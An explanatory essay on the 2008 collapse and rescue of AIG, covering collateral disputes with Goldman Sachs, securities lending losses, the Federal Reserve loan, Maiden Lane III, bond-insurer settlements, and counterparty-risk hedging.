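### The dispute with Goldman Sachs

In July 2007 Goldman Sachs began to cut the value of its super-senior CDO positions significantly. It later said that its disputes with AIG arose because it had been more conservative than other institutions. Its first demand was for $1.8 billion, which Goldman Sachs' *Responses to FCIC Requests* confirms. According to internal AIG e-mails described in Truthout's *Selffulfilling prophecy panel pushes Goldman on AIG collapse*, Goldman executives threatened to stop making certain complex trades with AIG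 unless it paid, but AIG refused.

Goldman reduced its demand to $1.2 billion over six days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Goldman Sachs execs defend pursuit of payments from AIG* (2010). Cassano saw the changing figures as evidence that nobody knew what the securities were worth, according to the Inquiry Commission's memo of his interview, reported by Business Insider. Goldman's finance chief, David Viniar, told the Commission that valuing the securities took judgement and that the bank had done its best in a difficult market. The bank said in a written defence, reported in Business Insurance's *Goldman defends its collateral calls to AIG*, that it marked its positions to market as a matter of discipline and had used other market information to price the CDOs.

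AIG argued that the market had stopped working. Hardly anyone was trading the CDOs, so a low quoted price might reflect a shortage of buyers more than the value of the mortgages behind the securities. This argument had some merit, and Goldman's first figure was far from certain, since Goldman cut it by a third in six days. But AIG's own valuations were hard to defend. Business Insider reports that in January 2008 AIG was still assuming full value for some of the disputed securities, an assumption Goldman executives called "incredible". By the end of September 2008, AIG had itself recorded $33 billion of losses on the multi-sector swaps.

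The contracts offered no easy way to settle disagreements about market value, because there were few trades to check a valuation against. AIG gave way gradually. According to a New York Times report quoted in Truthdig's *Goldman’s Hand in AIG’s Collapse*, AIG had paid Goldman $2 billion by 28 January 2008, when executives of the two companies held a conference call about the dispute. AIG wanted some of the money back. The Oversight Panel explains that AIG could not hold out against many buyers at once, because other firms might conclude that it was unwilling or unable to pay and stop lending to it.

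Goldman's critics say that it helped bring AIG down. The bank received more cash collateral when valuations were low, and it had also bought protection against AIG's default. Its demands put AIG under pressure, but other buyers demanded so much collateral that it is hard to treat Goldman as the main cause of the collapse.

### The calls from June to September 2008

AIG's position weakened in late 2007, when the rating agencies downgraded many of the CDOs it covered. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch also reported large losses on similar securities, so AIG could no longer easily claim that Goldman's prices were unusual. By the end of March 2008, AIG had posted about $7 billion of collateral on its multi-sector swaps.

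Standard & Poor's (S&P) cut AIG's rating by one level to AA-minus in May, largely because of a $5.9 billion loss on the swaps. AIG raised $20 billion of new capital that month, but the collateral calls continued. One more cut would take the company out of the double-A range, in which many of its thresholds applied. McDonald and Paulson's figures for the following months cover only the multi-sector CDO swaps.

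| Date in 2008 | Demanded by all buyers ($ billion) | Posted by AIG ($ billion) | Shortfall ($ billion) | Demanded by Goldman Sachs ($ billion) | Demanded by Société Générale ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 12 September | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| 15 September | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| 16 September | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 9.8 |

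At the end of June, Goldman was demanding collateral equal to 44 percent of the amount AIG had protected for it the previous December, while Société Générale was demanding only 10 percent. Goldman's lower threshold explains just a small part of the gap. The two banks also held different securities and may have valued them differently. By 16 September the gap had mostly closed, with Goldman demanding 59 percent and Société Générale 53 percent, but this doesn't prove that Goldman's earlier prices were right.

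On Monday 15 September all three large rating agencies downgraded AIG, and S&P cut it by three levels to A-minus. Total collateral demands were $8.6 billion higher than on the previous Friday. Société Générale accounted for $5.5 billion of the increase and Goldman for $1.1 billion. An 8 percent threshold on all of Société Générale's swaps would have accounted for only about $1.5 billion, so other contract terms or lower valuations must explain much of the rise in its demand.

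The Oversight Panel puts the effect of the downgrades at $20 billion, including payments on contracts that the downgrades allowed other parties to end. McDonald and Paulson's figure of $8.6 billion covers only the increase in collateral demands on the CDO swaps.

### The other bet on mortgages

AIG was also losing money on mortgage securities it had bought itself. Its life insurance companies owned large amounts of corporate bonds, which a central unit lent to banks and brokers in exchange for cash, a practice called securities lending. A borrower may want a particular bond to deliver to a customer or to bet that its price will fall. The lender invests the cash, pays the borrower part of the return and keeps the rest. When the borrower returns the bond, the lender has to repay the cash.

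Suppose an insurer lends a $100 million bond for a month and receives $102 million in cash. If it keeps the money in short-term government debt, it can easily repay the borrower. If it buys mortgage securities and their price falls by 40 percent, they are worth only about $61 million when repayment is due. The insurer can avoid selling them by lending the bond to another borrower for the same amount of cash. If the new borrower will provide only $90 million, the insurer must find the other $12 million elsewhere.

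AIG lent securities on a large scale and took much more risk with the cash collateral than most lenders did. McDonald and Paulson report that its outstanding loans grew from less than $30 billion at the end of 2003 to a peak of $88.4 billion in the third quarter of 2007. At the end of that year, 65 percent of the invested cash was in assets directly or indirectly sensitive to house prices and mortgage defaults. Lenders in an industry survey had an average of 33 percent in mortgage securities, other asset-backed securities and CDOs. Nearly all of AIG's loans lasted only a month, but the investments could take years to pay off.

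The lending unit began buying mortgage securities in late 2005, around the time Financial Products decided to stop covering new subprime CDOs. AIG therefore increased one exposure to mortgages while trying to limit the other. To estimate its total risk, AIG would have needed to know how the two positions moved together, and the Oversight Panel doubts that it understood the securities behind its swaps well enough to do so.

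This second bet added to the swap buyers' wrong-way risk, because a fall in mortgage prices increased what AIG owed them and also reduced the value of assets elsewhere in the company. The parent had guaranteed some of the insurers' losses, and it raised that guarantee from $500 million in 2007 to $5 billion in June 2008.

The two groups of creditors then made each other's position worse:

1. Losses and collateral calls on the swaps made securities borrowers doubt AIG. They shortened their loans from one or three months to a few days or overnight, and increasingly asked for their cash back.
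2. To keep borrowers, AIG accepted less cash for its bonds, in some cases only 90 percent of their value. The parent made up the difference, and by the end of August it had provided $3.3 billion to cover the lending programme's shortfalls.
3. That left the parent with less cash for the swap buyers. Losses on the mortgage securities also weakened the group's finances and put pressure on its credit rating, and downgrades increased the swap calls.

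Borrowers had good reason to end their loans early. In an ordinary bankruptcy they could have kept the borrowed bonds and lost little. But state law governs the failure of insurance companies, and Texas was the only relevant state that had adopted the model rules giving borrowers the same rights. Insurers in other states had supplied 42 percent of the securities, so borrowers might have faced a delay or a lawsuit. On 15 September AIG paid out $5.2 billion to securities borrowers. Between 12 and 30 September they demanded the return of about $24 billion.

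### Which exposure did more damage

The Oversight Panel and McDonald and Paulson agree that credit default swaps and securities lending both helped to bring AIG down, but the Panel gives the swaps more weight. In its account, collateral calls on the swaps drained AIG's cash and frightened its creditors, which exposed the weakness in securities lending. McDonald and Paulson stress that the two businesses' losses were similar in size. They estimate that the businesses had lost about $50 billion in total by 16 September, and that securities lending lost about $21 billion in 2008.

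Insurance regulators described an order of events close to the Panel's. They told the Panel that without the trouble at Financial Products they could have wound down the lending programme gradually, and that securities lending alone would not have made the insurers insolvent. They had begun working on the problem in 2007, and by September 2008 the American lending pool had shrunk from $76 billion to $58 billion. However, one regulator's testimony relied partly on money from AIG's parent, and the Panel called it a big assumption that the parent would have had this money to spare.

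McDonald and Paulson's figures on the life insurers also count against the regulators' view. They found that eight of eleven AIG life companies, each with more than $5 billion of assets, would have ended 2008 with negative regulatory capital without the new capital they received after the rescue. But the insurers lost money partly because borrowers were leaving and they had to sell mortgage securities at very low prices. The same portfolio might have lost less in a slow wind-down, so the figures do not show what would have happened without the swaps.

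The Panel's account explains more convincingly what started the run, but McDonald and Paulson's better explains how much money AIG needed. Even without collateral calls on the swaps, AIG would have held tens of billions of dollars in mortgage securities that it could not sell at an acceptable price and had financed with loans that came due every month. A rescue that dealt only with the swaps would not have solved that problem.

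### The rescue

AIG's regulated insurance subsidiaries held most of the assets that it could sell quickly. To protect policyholders, regulators restricted how much cash the subsidiaries could send to the parent. On Friday 12 September, AIG executives told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the parent had $8 billion in cash, enough for two weeks. They said that a downgrade, which they expected the following week, could force the parent to pay $18.6 billion within days.

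AIG was also losing lenders in the commercial paper market, which it relied on for short-term loans without collateral. Two of its subsidiaries could no longer replace all of their commercial paper as it came due, so the parent company had to lend them the difference. AIG's estimate of the money it needed rose from $20 billion on Friday to $40 billion on Saturday evening. By Sunday night it had reached $50 billion according to Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, and $60 billion according to AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad.

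That weekend, AIG asked Warren Buffett to buy its property insurance business for $25 billion, but he did not find it attractive and would have had trouble raising the money. The private equity investor Christopher Flowers proposed a takeover with the German insurer Allianz, and said he was astonished when AIG's board dismissed it immediately. Willumstad told the Inquiry Commission that every possible deal required government help, and that officials had assured him there would be none.

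The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy early on Monday. Timothy Geithner, the president of the New York Fed, then asked Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase to organise a private loan for AIG. Bankers drew up terms for a $75 billion loan, but the effort had failed by the next morning. The banks could not work out exactly how much AIG needed, and after Lehman's failure they wanted to keep their own cash. One bank also thought AIG had too little collateral to support the loan.

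On the evening of Tuesday 16 September the Federal Reserve announced a loan of up to $85 billion. Its emergency power to lend to companies other than banks required security, so AIG pledged its assets, including shares in its insurance companies. The interest rate was 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to one another, and the government received the right to 79.9 percent of the company. AIG borrowed $14 billion that evening.

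Fed staff had warned that AIG's failure could do more damage than Lehman's. AIG had about $20 billion of commercial paper outstanding, compared with about $5.7 billion for Lehman. Lehman's paper had just pushed a money market fund's assets below $1 a share, which made investors in other funds anxious to withdraw. AIG also insured millions of households, and it stood behind about $38 billion of contracts that protected the value of workers' pension savings. European banks would also have lost their capital relief if AIG had failed.

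AIG's failure would have caused fairly modest direct losses to most buyers of the CDO swaps. McDonald and Paulson compared the unpaid collateral with the equity of the six banks to which AIG owed the most. The largest shortfall, at Société Générale, was less than 8 percent of the bank's equity. But to restore their previous ratio of equity to assets through asset sales, the six banks would have had to sell about $312 billion. Other firms would not have known which banks were exposed, or by how much, and the buyers would again have owned mortgage CDOs without protection.

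Some officials had doubts about helping AIG. Adam Ashcraft of the New York Fed thought that the company's warnings about selling assets in a hurry were an attempt to scare the authorities into lending. A colleague listed other objections in a memo: a loan might not be large enough, could reward bad risk management, and would look incoherent after the government had refused to save Lehman. The Fed believed that AIG's assets exceeded its debts, although staff told the Fed's policy committee that it was unclear whether the company was solvent.

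The Oversight Panel rejected the officials' claim that their only options were bankruptcy and a complete rescue. It argued that they should have organised private help earlier, and could have made the loan conditional on AIG's creditors accepting less than they were owed. The Treasury replied that officials had only hours to decide while the world economy was close to collapse. That is a reasonable defence of the decision on 16 September, but it does not explain why they did not act earlier. On 29 July, Willumstad had asked Geithner about borrowing from the Fed, and Geithner had answered that such a loan could make a run on AIG more likely. Geithner later told the Panel that paying all creditors in full had been necessary to stop a panic.

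## What the buyers recovered, and whether the losses were real

AIG's customers eventually received full face value for about $62 billion of the mortgage CDOs it had covered. Most customers of the bond insurers gave up their protection for a fraction of the amount insured.

Credit protection can fail in three ways. The seller may never pay everything it owes. It may pay in full but late, which forces the buyer to find cash elsewhere. Or it may owe nothing yet but look so weak that the protection loses most of its market value.

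| Protection | Did the seller pay less than it owed? | Did it pay late? | Did its promise lose value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG's swaps on mortgage CDOs | No, because of the rescue | Yes, with $11.4 billion of collateral demands unmet on 16 September 2008 | Yes, and some buyers paid for protection against AIG itself |
| ACA's swaps | Yes | It never met its collateral calls | Yes, and Merrill Lynch valued its swaps at zero |
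| Ambac's and FGIC's guarantees on CDOs | Yes | Yes, in part over many years | Yes |
| Insurance on sound municipal bonds | No, because the issuers kept paying | Nothing fell due | Yes |

### How Maiden Lane III paid AIG's customers

The Federal Reserve's loan in September 2008 kept AIG from failing, but AIG's customers could still demand more collateral whenever CDO prices fell. The company was due to report another large loss on 10 November, which would probably have led to a downgrade and more collateral demands. *Financial Crisis* (2011), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency, says the New York Fed wanted a solution in place by then.

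The New York Fed set up a company called Maiden Lane III to buy the CDOs from AIG's customers, who cancelled their swaps in return. The New York Fed lent the company $24.3 billion. AIG contributed another $5 billion to absorb the first losses, but it had borrowed that money from the New York Fed too.

Suppose a bank owns a $1 billion CDO that is now worth $470 million, and AIG has already posted $530 million of collateral. Maiden Lane III buys the CDO for $470 million and the bank keeps the collateral, so it ends up with the full $1 billion. If AIG has posted $560 million, the bank receives only $440 million for the CDO, and Maiden Lane III pays the other $30 million to AIG.

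McDonald and Paulson report that AIG had posted $18.5 billion of collateral on these CDOs before its rescue, and the Congressional Oversight Panel found that AIG posted another $16.5 billion afterwards. Maiden Lane III then paid the customers $26.8 billion in cash.

GAO traces about $47 billion of the $62 billion, or 76 percent, to New York Fed loans, though some press reports treated the whole sum as a gift from taxpayers. McDonald and Paulson estimate a much smaller direct benefit to AIG's customers of $17.7 billion, the collateral that AIG posted on all its swaps after the rescue. This excludes the earlier collateral, which customers could have kept in a bankruptcy, and Maiden Lane III's payments, for which it received assets. The two estimates are compatible because GAO traced the source of the money, while McDonald and Paulson estimated how much of it customers would otherwise have lacked.

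If AIG had gone bankrupt on 16 September, its customers would have had $18.5 billion of collateral, plus the CDOs, which Maiden Lane III valued at $29.3 billion that autumn. Together these come to about 77 cents per dollar of face value, 47 from the CDOs and 30 from the collateral. The other 23 cents came from the rescue. This probably understates what the rescue was worth to them, since AIG's bankruptcy could have pushed CDO prices even lower.

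### The discounts the New York Fed did not get

The Federal Reserve Board approved Maiden Lane III on the understanding that the New York Fed would negotiate discounts with AIG's customers. An adviser had worked out three possible discounts, which would have saved $1.1 billion to $6.4 billion, or 1.6 to 9.6 percent of the CDOs' face value. The argument for a discount was that the customers would get cash immediately, need less capital and no longer depend on a weak seller. Some governors also worried that full payment would look too generous.

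The customers objected to discounts, and the New York Fed stopped asking for them before all the customers had replied. GAO found that the New York Fed described a broader effort to get discounts than the customers remembered. Officials said they had little bargaining power and could not risk the whole plan.

Even with the largest discount, the customers would have kept around 90 cents on the dollar, well above the 77 cents they could have expected if AIG had failed in September. But the September rescue had weakened the New York Fed's bargaining position by showing that the government would not let AIG fail. A bank that expected the support to continue had no reason to accept less than full payment.

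The New York Fed also rejected two plans that could have reduced its loan or made it safer. Under the first, AIG's customers would have lent some of the money to Maiden Lane III and borne any losses beyond AIG's $5 billion. An adviser thought the negotiations could take a year or more. The second would have moved the swaps to a new company, which would have paid only if a CDO defaulted. The customers would have had to hand over their collateral to that company, and officials doubted that the New York Fed could legally support it.

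Lack of time is a fair defence of the simplest plan but a weaker defence of abandoning the discounts, because the New York Fed gave up on them before it knew which customers would refuse.

### Merrill Lynch's sale and settlement

Merrill Lynch had sold most of its mortgage CDOs less than two months before AIG's rescue, on much worse terms. Merrill Lynch (2008) announced on 28 July 2008 that it was selling CDOs with a face value of $30.6 billion for $6.7 billion, or 22 cents on the dollar. It had valued them at $11.1 billion a month earlier.

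The buyer, an affiliate of the investment firm Lone Star, put up only about a quarter of the price. Merrill lent it the rest, about $5 billion, and could recover the loan only from the CDOs. If the CDOs had brought in $3 billion, Lone Star would have lost its $1.7 billion and Merrill another $2 billion. A buyer paying entirely in cash would probably have offered less than 22 cents on the dollar. Even so, Structured Credit Investor (2008) reported that some observers saw the price as a possible benchmark for other banks and bond insurers.

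Merrill also accepted $500 million to end all the CDO protection it had bought from XL Capital Assurance, a subsidiary of Security Capital Assurance. The protection covered $3.7 billion of CDOs, which had lost about $2.5 billion in value, so Merrill recovered 13 percent of the amount insured and 20 percent of the loss. It had already marked the protection down to $1 billion because of the insurer's weakness.

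Morningstar's *Merrill Lynch* described the deal as taking guaranteed cash to avoid the risk that the insurer would become insolvent. If Merrill could otherwise have received only the full $2.5 billion or nothing, settling made sense unless Merrill thought the chance of full payment was above 20 percent. In an insolvency, Merrill would probably have recovered something, but perhaps only after years.

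The insurer could afford the settlement because its former parent, XL Capital, paid $1.78 billion in cash and issued eight million shares to Security Capital. New York's insurance superintendent, Eric Dinallo, brokered the arrangement, according to Insurance Journal's *Merrill, XL to Bail Out Bond Insurer Security Capital* (2008). Merrill's $500 million therefore also depended on outside money, though not from the government.

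The CDOs covered by this protection were among those Merrill sold. If they fetched the average price of 22 cents, Merrill recovered about 35 cents per dollar of face value, including the settlement. AIG's customers received 100 cents four months later. Their CDOs were worth more than Merrill's, they held collateral, and the government would not let their protection seller fail.

### Settlements with other bond insurers

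Dinallo said Merrill's settlement could be a "template" for other banks, The Bond Buyer reported in *Ambac to Settle a CDO Exposure*. In this kind of settlement, called a commutation, the buyer gives up its protection for a single payment. Some insurers paid partly in surplus notes, which are debt that an insurer can repay only with its regulator's permission.

| Insurer and date | Protection given up | Cash | Surplus notes | Cash as a share of the amount insured | Cash and notes as a share |
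|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL Capital Assurance, July 2008 | $3.74 billion | $500 million | None | 13% | 13% |
| Ambac, August 2008 | $1.4 billion | $850 million | None | 61% | 61% |
| ACA, August 2008 | $65 billion | $209 million | Nearly $1 billion | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| FGIC, August 2008 | $1.875 billion | $200 million | None | 11% | 11% |
| Ambac, November 2008 | $3.5 billion | $1 billion | None | 29% | 29% |
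| Ambac, June 2010, mortgage CDOs | $16.4 billion | $2.6 billion | $2 billion | 16% | 28% |
| Ambac, June 2010, other assets | $1.4 billion | $96.5 million | None | 7% | 7% |

These shares are percentages of the amount insured, so a buyer may have recovered a larger share of its loss. If a bank has insured a $100 million bond and loses $30 million on it, a payment of 30 percent covers the whole loss. In August 2008 Ambac paid 61 percent on the CDO, which had estimated losses of 75 to 95 percent, so the payment covered roughly two thirds to four fifths of the estimated loss.

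ACA's figures look worst partly because it had insured so many sound bonds. S&P's stress test in December 2007 put ACA's losses at about $2.85 billion. ACA's customers recovered 7 percent of that in cash, or 42 percent including the notes, whose amount comes from The Bond Buyer's *ACA Financial Guaranty Names New CEO Board of Directors*. But the notes paid no interest and ranked behind all of ACA's other creditors, as The Bond Buyer's *The Restructuring of ACA Model or Cautionary Tale* explains, so they were worth far less than face value. The customers also took ownership of the company, which still had to honour $7.3 billion of other policies.

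FGIC paid the French bank Calyon $200 million, according to The Bond Buyer's *MBIA to Reinsure $184B of FGIC's U.S. Public Finance Book*. Ambac's November settlement covered four CDOs, two of them built from slices of other CDOs, according to Risk.net's *Ambac to commute $3.5 billion in CDO exposure*.

By June 2010 Ambac was negotiating under the supervision of Wisconsin's insurance regulator. Moody's judged that Ambac's settlements that month were at a "substantial discount" to the expected loss (PropertyCasualty360, 2010). The banks therefore accepted less than Moody's thought they would eventually be owed, which left more for Ambac's remaining policyholders. The settlement notes carried 5.1 percent annual interest and matured in 2020, but if the regulator withheld approval for payment, both principal and interest would keep accumulating until it gave approval.

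Many other holders of Ambac's policies received a quarter of their claims in cash and the rest in surplus notes, as Ambac later told a Wisconsin court.

FGIC's remaining policyholders had to wait much longer. Slavin's *Based on Rehab Plan, FGIC Will Pay 15% on Claims* reports that the plan filed by New York's regulator would at first pay only 15 percent of each claim. The plan took effect in August 2013. The share paid in cash rose to 38.5 percent in September 2018 and 66 percent in December 2025, according to FGIC's *Policyholder Information Center*. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a dollar paid after twelve years is worth about 56 cents, so a policyholder with an early claim has lost more than the unpaid 34 percent.

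MBIA's May 2013 settlement with Bank of America gives no recovery rate, because the buyer of the protection paid the seller. Bank of America, which had taken over Merrill, gave up $7.4 billion of MBIA's policies and paid MBIA a net $1.7 billion. MBIA had sued Countrywide, a mortgage lender that Bank of America had also bought, over the quality of loans behind bonds that MBIA insured. The net payment was the value of that lawsuit minus the value of the policies. If the lawsuit was worth $3 billion, for example, the policies were worth about $1.3 billion to Bank of America.

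That sum leaves out other terms of the deal. Bank of America also received the right to buy 9.94 million MBIA shares at a fixed price, and it gave MBIA's insurance company a $500 million credit line (Bank of America, 2013).

### Whether the protected assets were sound

AIG had argued that low prices for the CDOs might reflect only a shortage of buyers. Cassano went further and called the CDOs "money good", meaning they would eventually pay in full.

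To test this, McDonald and Paulson looked for principal losses through October 2014 on the securities that Maiden Lane III had bought. CDO issuers do not report these losses until the CDO matures, so two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia examined the bonds inside each CDO and calculated how much of the bonds' losses reached the tranche that AIG had covered. They had data on 146 of the 155 securities.

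| | When Maiden Lane III bought them | When it sold them | October 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal still outstanding | $68.8 billion | $45.8 billion | $29.5 billion |
| Principal written down so far | $0 | $5.7 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Share of securities with write-downs | 0% | 47% | 59% |

The figures cover each entire security, including any part that Maiden Lane III did not own. By October 2014, the write-downs equaled 12 percent of the original $82.5 billion, and more than half of the securities had suffered some loss. The claim that the CDOs were "money good" was therefore false. A super-senior tranche is the last to lose principal, so the final losses may be much larger.

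The write-downs were nevertheless much smaller than the price falls of 2008. Maiden Lane III paid 47 percent of face value, a 53 percent discount. Of the principal outstanding at that time, holders had lost 14 percent by October 2014, and it was still unclear whether another 43 percent would be repaid. If half of that were also lost, the total loss would be 36 percent. In November 2008 an adviser to the New York Fed had forecast losses on a similar portfolio of 32 percent in its base case and 54 percent under extreme stress. Buyers in 2008 evidently wanted compensation for the uncertainty and the long wait as well as for expected losses.

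Cassano was therefore right that market prices could overstate eventual losses, but wrong that there would be none. His defence is also of little use in judging the bond insurers' CDOs, because AIG had largely stopped covering new subprime CDOs at the end of 2005. When Merrill sold CDOs for 22 cents on the dollar, it mostly kept those backed by loans from 2005 or earlier.

Maiden Lane III gained about 35 percent on its CDOs, compared with 21 percent on the index that McDonald and Paulson used as a benchmark. It bought the CDOs for $29.3 billion, collected $17.1 billion of interest and principal, and sold what was left for $22.6 billion, mainly in 2012.

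The profit shows that the CDOs were worth more than Maiden Lane III paid for them, but not that they were worth their face value. Maiden Lane III's total receipts of $39.7 billion, including interest, were 64 percent of the face value. AIG's customers had received about $62 billion for the same securities, so AIG and Maiden Lane III together paid about $22 billion more than the assets brought in. Maiden Lane III could make a profit because AIG's collateral had already covered the difference between face value and market price.

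The sale price is also evidence that panic alone did not cause the CDOs' losses. By 2012 the panic was over, yet bidders paid only 50 cents for each dollar of remaining principal.

### Illiquid or insolvent

A company is illiquid if it cannot raise cash in time to pay its bills, and insolvent if its assets are worth less than its debts. An illiquid company can survive with a loan and repay it later, but if a company is insolvent, somebody has to take a loss, however long its creditors wait.

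AIG was certainly illiquid on 16 September 2008. Its solvency is harder to judge because it depends on what the assets were worth. AIG lost $99.3 billion in 2008, more than the $96 billion of equity it had at the end of 2007. Some of that loss came from valuing or selling securities at crisis prices, so part of it might have reversed if AIG had been able to wait. McDonald and Paulson conclude that AIG had problems with both liquidity and solvency.

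AIG had repaid the Federal Reserve's credit line by January 2011, but this doesn't show that it was solvent when it borrowed, because the repayment came partly from new government capital. The Treasury bought $40 billion of AIG's preferred shares in November 2008, and AIG used the money to reduce its debt to the Federal Reserve.

At ACA the distinction depended on when collateral was due. An official at Maryland's insurance regulator said the company was solvent "unless and until that collateral call is due", according to The Bond Buyer's *ACA Capital Signs Third Forebearance*. As long as ACA's customers kept postponing their demand for collateral, the regulator saw no reason to take over the company.

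The larger bond insurers faced few sudden demands for cash, so illiquidity explains much less of their failure. FGIC had still not paid its claims in full after twelve years, which is strong evidence that it was insolvent. The commutations are weaker evidence, because the banks settled before anyone knew how large the losses would be, and some may have accepted too little.

AIG's customers were paid in full and ACA's were not, but the government rescued AIG, so the payments don't show that AIG was the sounder seller. Suppose a seller fails in half of all mortgage crises, and the government rescues it in nine out of ten of those failures. Its customers would go unpaid in only 5 percent of crises, so anyone judging the seller by its payments would think it fails a tenth as often as it does. Its customers would also depend on a government decision that the seller does not control. The government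 rescued AIG one day after letting Lehman Brothers fail, and nothing in AIG's swaps entitled the buyers to a rescue.

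## How buyers and regulators have tried to cover the seller's failure

AIG's customers had no right to a government rescue, so a cautious buyer had to prepare for AIG's failure. It could set money aside, buy protection on AIG from another firm, demand collateral, or limit how much it bought from any one seller. Regulators later added central clearing and new capital rules. These remedies work well when the seller fails for reasons unrelated to the protected asset, but less well when both fail for the same reason.

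### Reserves

A bank's reserve against a seller's default normally equals the credit valuation adjustment (CVA), the loss it expects on average. Suppose a bank has 200 contracts, and each has a 0.5 percent chance in any year that the bond and the seller both fail, costing the bank $100 million. The bank reserves $500,000 for each contract, or $100 million in all. If the failures are unrelated, about one contract causes a loss each year, and the reserve roughly covers it. If all 200 cause losses together in a crisis that comes once in 200 years, the expected loss is the same, but in the crisis the bank loses $20 billion and has $100 million set aside.

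So even a reserve that allows fully for wrong-way risk does not cover the losses in a crisis. It can still discourage bad trades beforehand by making them look unprofitable. In the earlier example, where a bank bought a $1 billion tranche together with protection on it, a $12 million reserve would have turned an $11.6 million profit into a small loss, and the desk would have had no reason to make the trade.

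Merrill Lynch set aside most of its reserves too late, when its bond insurers were already weakening and every addition was itself a loss.

### Protection on the seller

A buyer can also purchase a credit default swap on the seller from a third firm. If the seller defaults, the third firm pays the loss that collateral does not cover. The buyer then depends on the third firm, which is more likely to fail when the seller defaults than in an ordinary year.

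Goldman Sachs cites such swaps in its published account to argue that it had no material direct exposure to AIG. It puts its total exposure in mid-September 2008 at about $10 billion, against which it held about $7.5 billion of collateral. It says it had fully hedged the other $2.5 billion, mainly with swaps on AIG. Goldman had decided in advance to buy hedges whenever its exposure passed a certain threshold, and they cost it more than $100 million.

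Goldman was mostly an intermediary in these deals, having sold its clients protection on CDOs and bought matching protection from AIG. SIGTARP, the special inspector general for the bank-rescue programme, reported Goldman's figures for November 2008, when Maiden Lane III ended $13.9 billion of this protection. Goldman held $8.4 billion of AIG's collateral, had bought protection on AIG that would pay slightly more than $1.2 billion, and valued the CDOs at $4.3 billion. Together these amounts covered the full $13.9 billion.

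Goldman was slow to reveal who had sold it the protection on AIG. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Summary of Requests for Information from Goldman Sachs*, the bank answered a question about the sellers with the amounts of its hedges but no names. Senator Charles Grassley then suggested a subpoena, and Goldman handed over a list, which he released in July 2010. The largest amounts named in ProgramBusiness' *Documents show that an AIG failure would have cost Goldman Sachs* are these:

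| Seller of protection on AIG | Amount on 15 September 2008 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Citigroup | 402 |
| Credit Suisse | 310 |
| Morgan Stanley | 243 |
| Funds managed by Pimco | 223 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 216 |
| Lehman Brothers | 175 |

Goldman had $1.7 billion of protection from almost 90 institutions. The amounts in the table add up to $1.57 billion. Taken at face value, they leave very little for the other 80 or so sellers, so the protection was concentrated among those listed in the table.

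The list also gives Goldman's uncollateralised exposure as $2.6 billion, $900 million more than the protection. Goldman had described its hedges as mainly swaps, so other hedges may account for the difference. If they don't, Goldman's claim to have been fully hedged was wrong.

The firms on the list raised more doubts than the total. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on the day the list covers. Business Standard's *Goldman relied on Citi, Lehman for AIG protection* points out that Citigroup later received the biggest government bailout of any American bank, and quotes an analyst who thought Goldman might have had trouble collecting.

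Goldman answered that the sellers posted collateral every day, mostly in cash. RealClearMarkets' *Some Backup For Goldman On AIG* (2010) accepts this and concludes that the sellers' weakness mattered little because Goldman already held most of the money.

Daily collateral doesn't fully protect the buyer, because it covers only what a swap is worth before the default. Suppose AIG's creditors would lose 60 cents on the dollar if it failed, and market prices imply a 40 percent chance that it will. A $100 million swap on AIG is then worth about $24 million, and its seller has posted that much. Once AIG defaults, the seller owes $60 million, so the buyer still depends on the seller for the other $36 million.

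If the amounts in the table are face values, Lehman and Citigroup would together have owed Goldman about $208 million beyond their collateral in this example, and all the sellers together would have owed about $612 million. Goldman Sachs argued, in its reply to questions about the inspector general's report, that several large institutions would have had to fail before it lost a material amount, and these figures support that. But several failures would have been far more likely after AIG's default than before it. An AIG default on 16 September would have come one day after Lehman's, and most of the other big sellers were banks facing the same market panic.

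SIGTARP also doubted that Goldman could have sold the CDOs for $4.3 billion in a market that AIG's failure would have damaged further. Goldman replied that its valuation already allowed for poor trading conditions and the possibility of AIG's failure. SIGTARP also pointed out that Goldman would have had to bear any later fall in the CDOs' value. Goldman conceded this in principle but said it had long experience of managing such risks.

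The later losses could have been much larger than any loss on Goldman's hedges. Goldman had bought about $20 billion of protection on CDOs from AIG, and if AIG had failed, Goldman would still have owed its clients the matching protection. Each further fall of 10 cents on the dollar could then have cost it $2 billion, more than three times the $612 million in the example. Goldman's claim is therefore fairly convincing only for losses up to the day of a default by AIG.

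Goldman's hedges also paid out only if AIG defaulted. If Goldman had accepted less than full payment from the New York Fed, it would have lost money on AIG's protection, and its swaps on AIG would have paid nothing. Goldman told SIGTARP that it refused a discount because it still owed its own clients the full amount.

### Collateral

Money that the buyer already holds is safer than another firm's promise. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, if AIG had gone bankrupt, almost all the buyers of its CDO protection would have ended their contracts, kept the collateral they had received, and become ordinary unsecured creditors for the rest of what they were owed. They could not have enforced further collateral calls, so a buyer that had lost a dispute over prices before the bankruptcy could not have obtained the disputed collateral afterwards. Goldman's $2.5 billion gap was collateral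 it had demanded from AIG but not received.

Collateral can also carry wrong-way risk. Suppose the Russian bank in the earlier example secures its promise to cover a fall in the ruble with Russian government bonds. If the ruble collapses, the bank is more likely to fail and the bonds are worth less. The Basel Committee warns banks about collateral whose value falls as the counterparty becomes more likely to default. Cash in a strong currency avoids this problem.

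More seriously, collateral replaces some of the seller's default risk with a risk that the seller runs out of cash. Suppose a seller has $10 billion of assets, including $1 billion in cash, and no debts apart from its protection on $20 billion of tranches, which will lose $1 billion over ten years. The seller could pay every claim if its contracts didn't require collateral. But if they do, a 10 percent fall in the tranches' market price lets the buyers demand $2 billion at once. If the seller cannot borrow or sell assets in time, it defaults, even though its assets are worth ten times the eventual claims.

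If the seller is insolvent, buyers who demand cash early benefit because they collect before the money runs out, which leaves less for other creditors. The Oversight Panel noted that a short-term government loan to AIG would have needed restrictions, since AIG might otherwise have passed the money to its swap customers. That would have better protected those customers in a later bankruptcy without bringing AIG any closer to survival.

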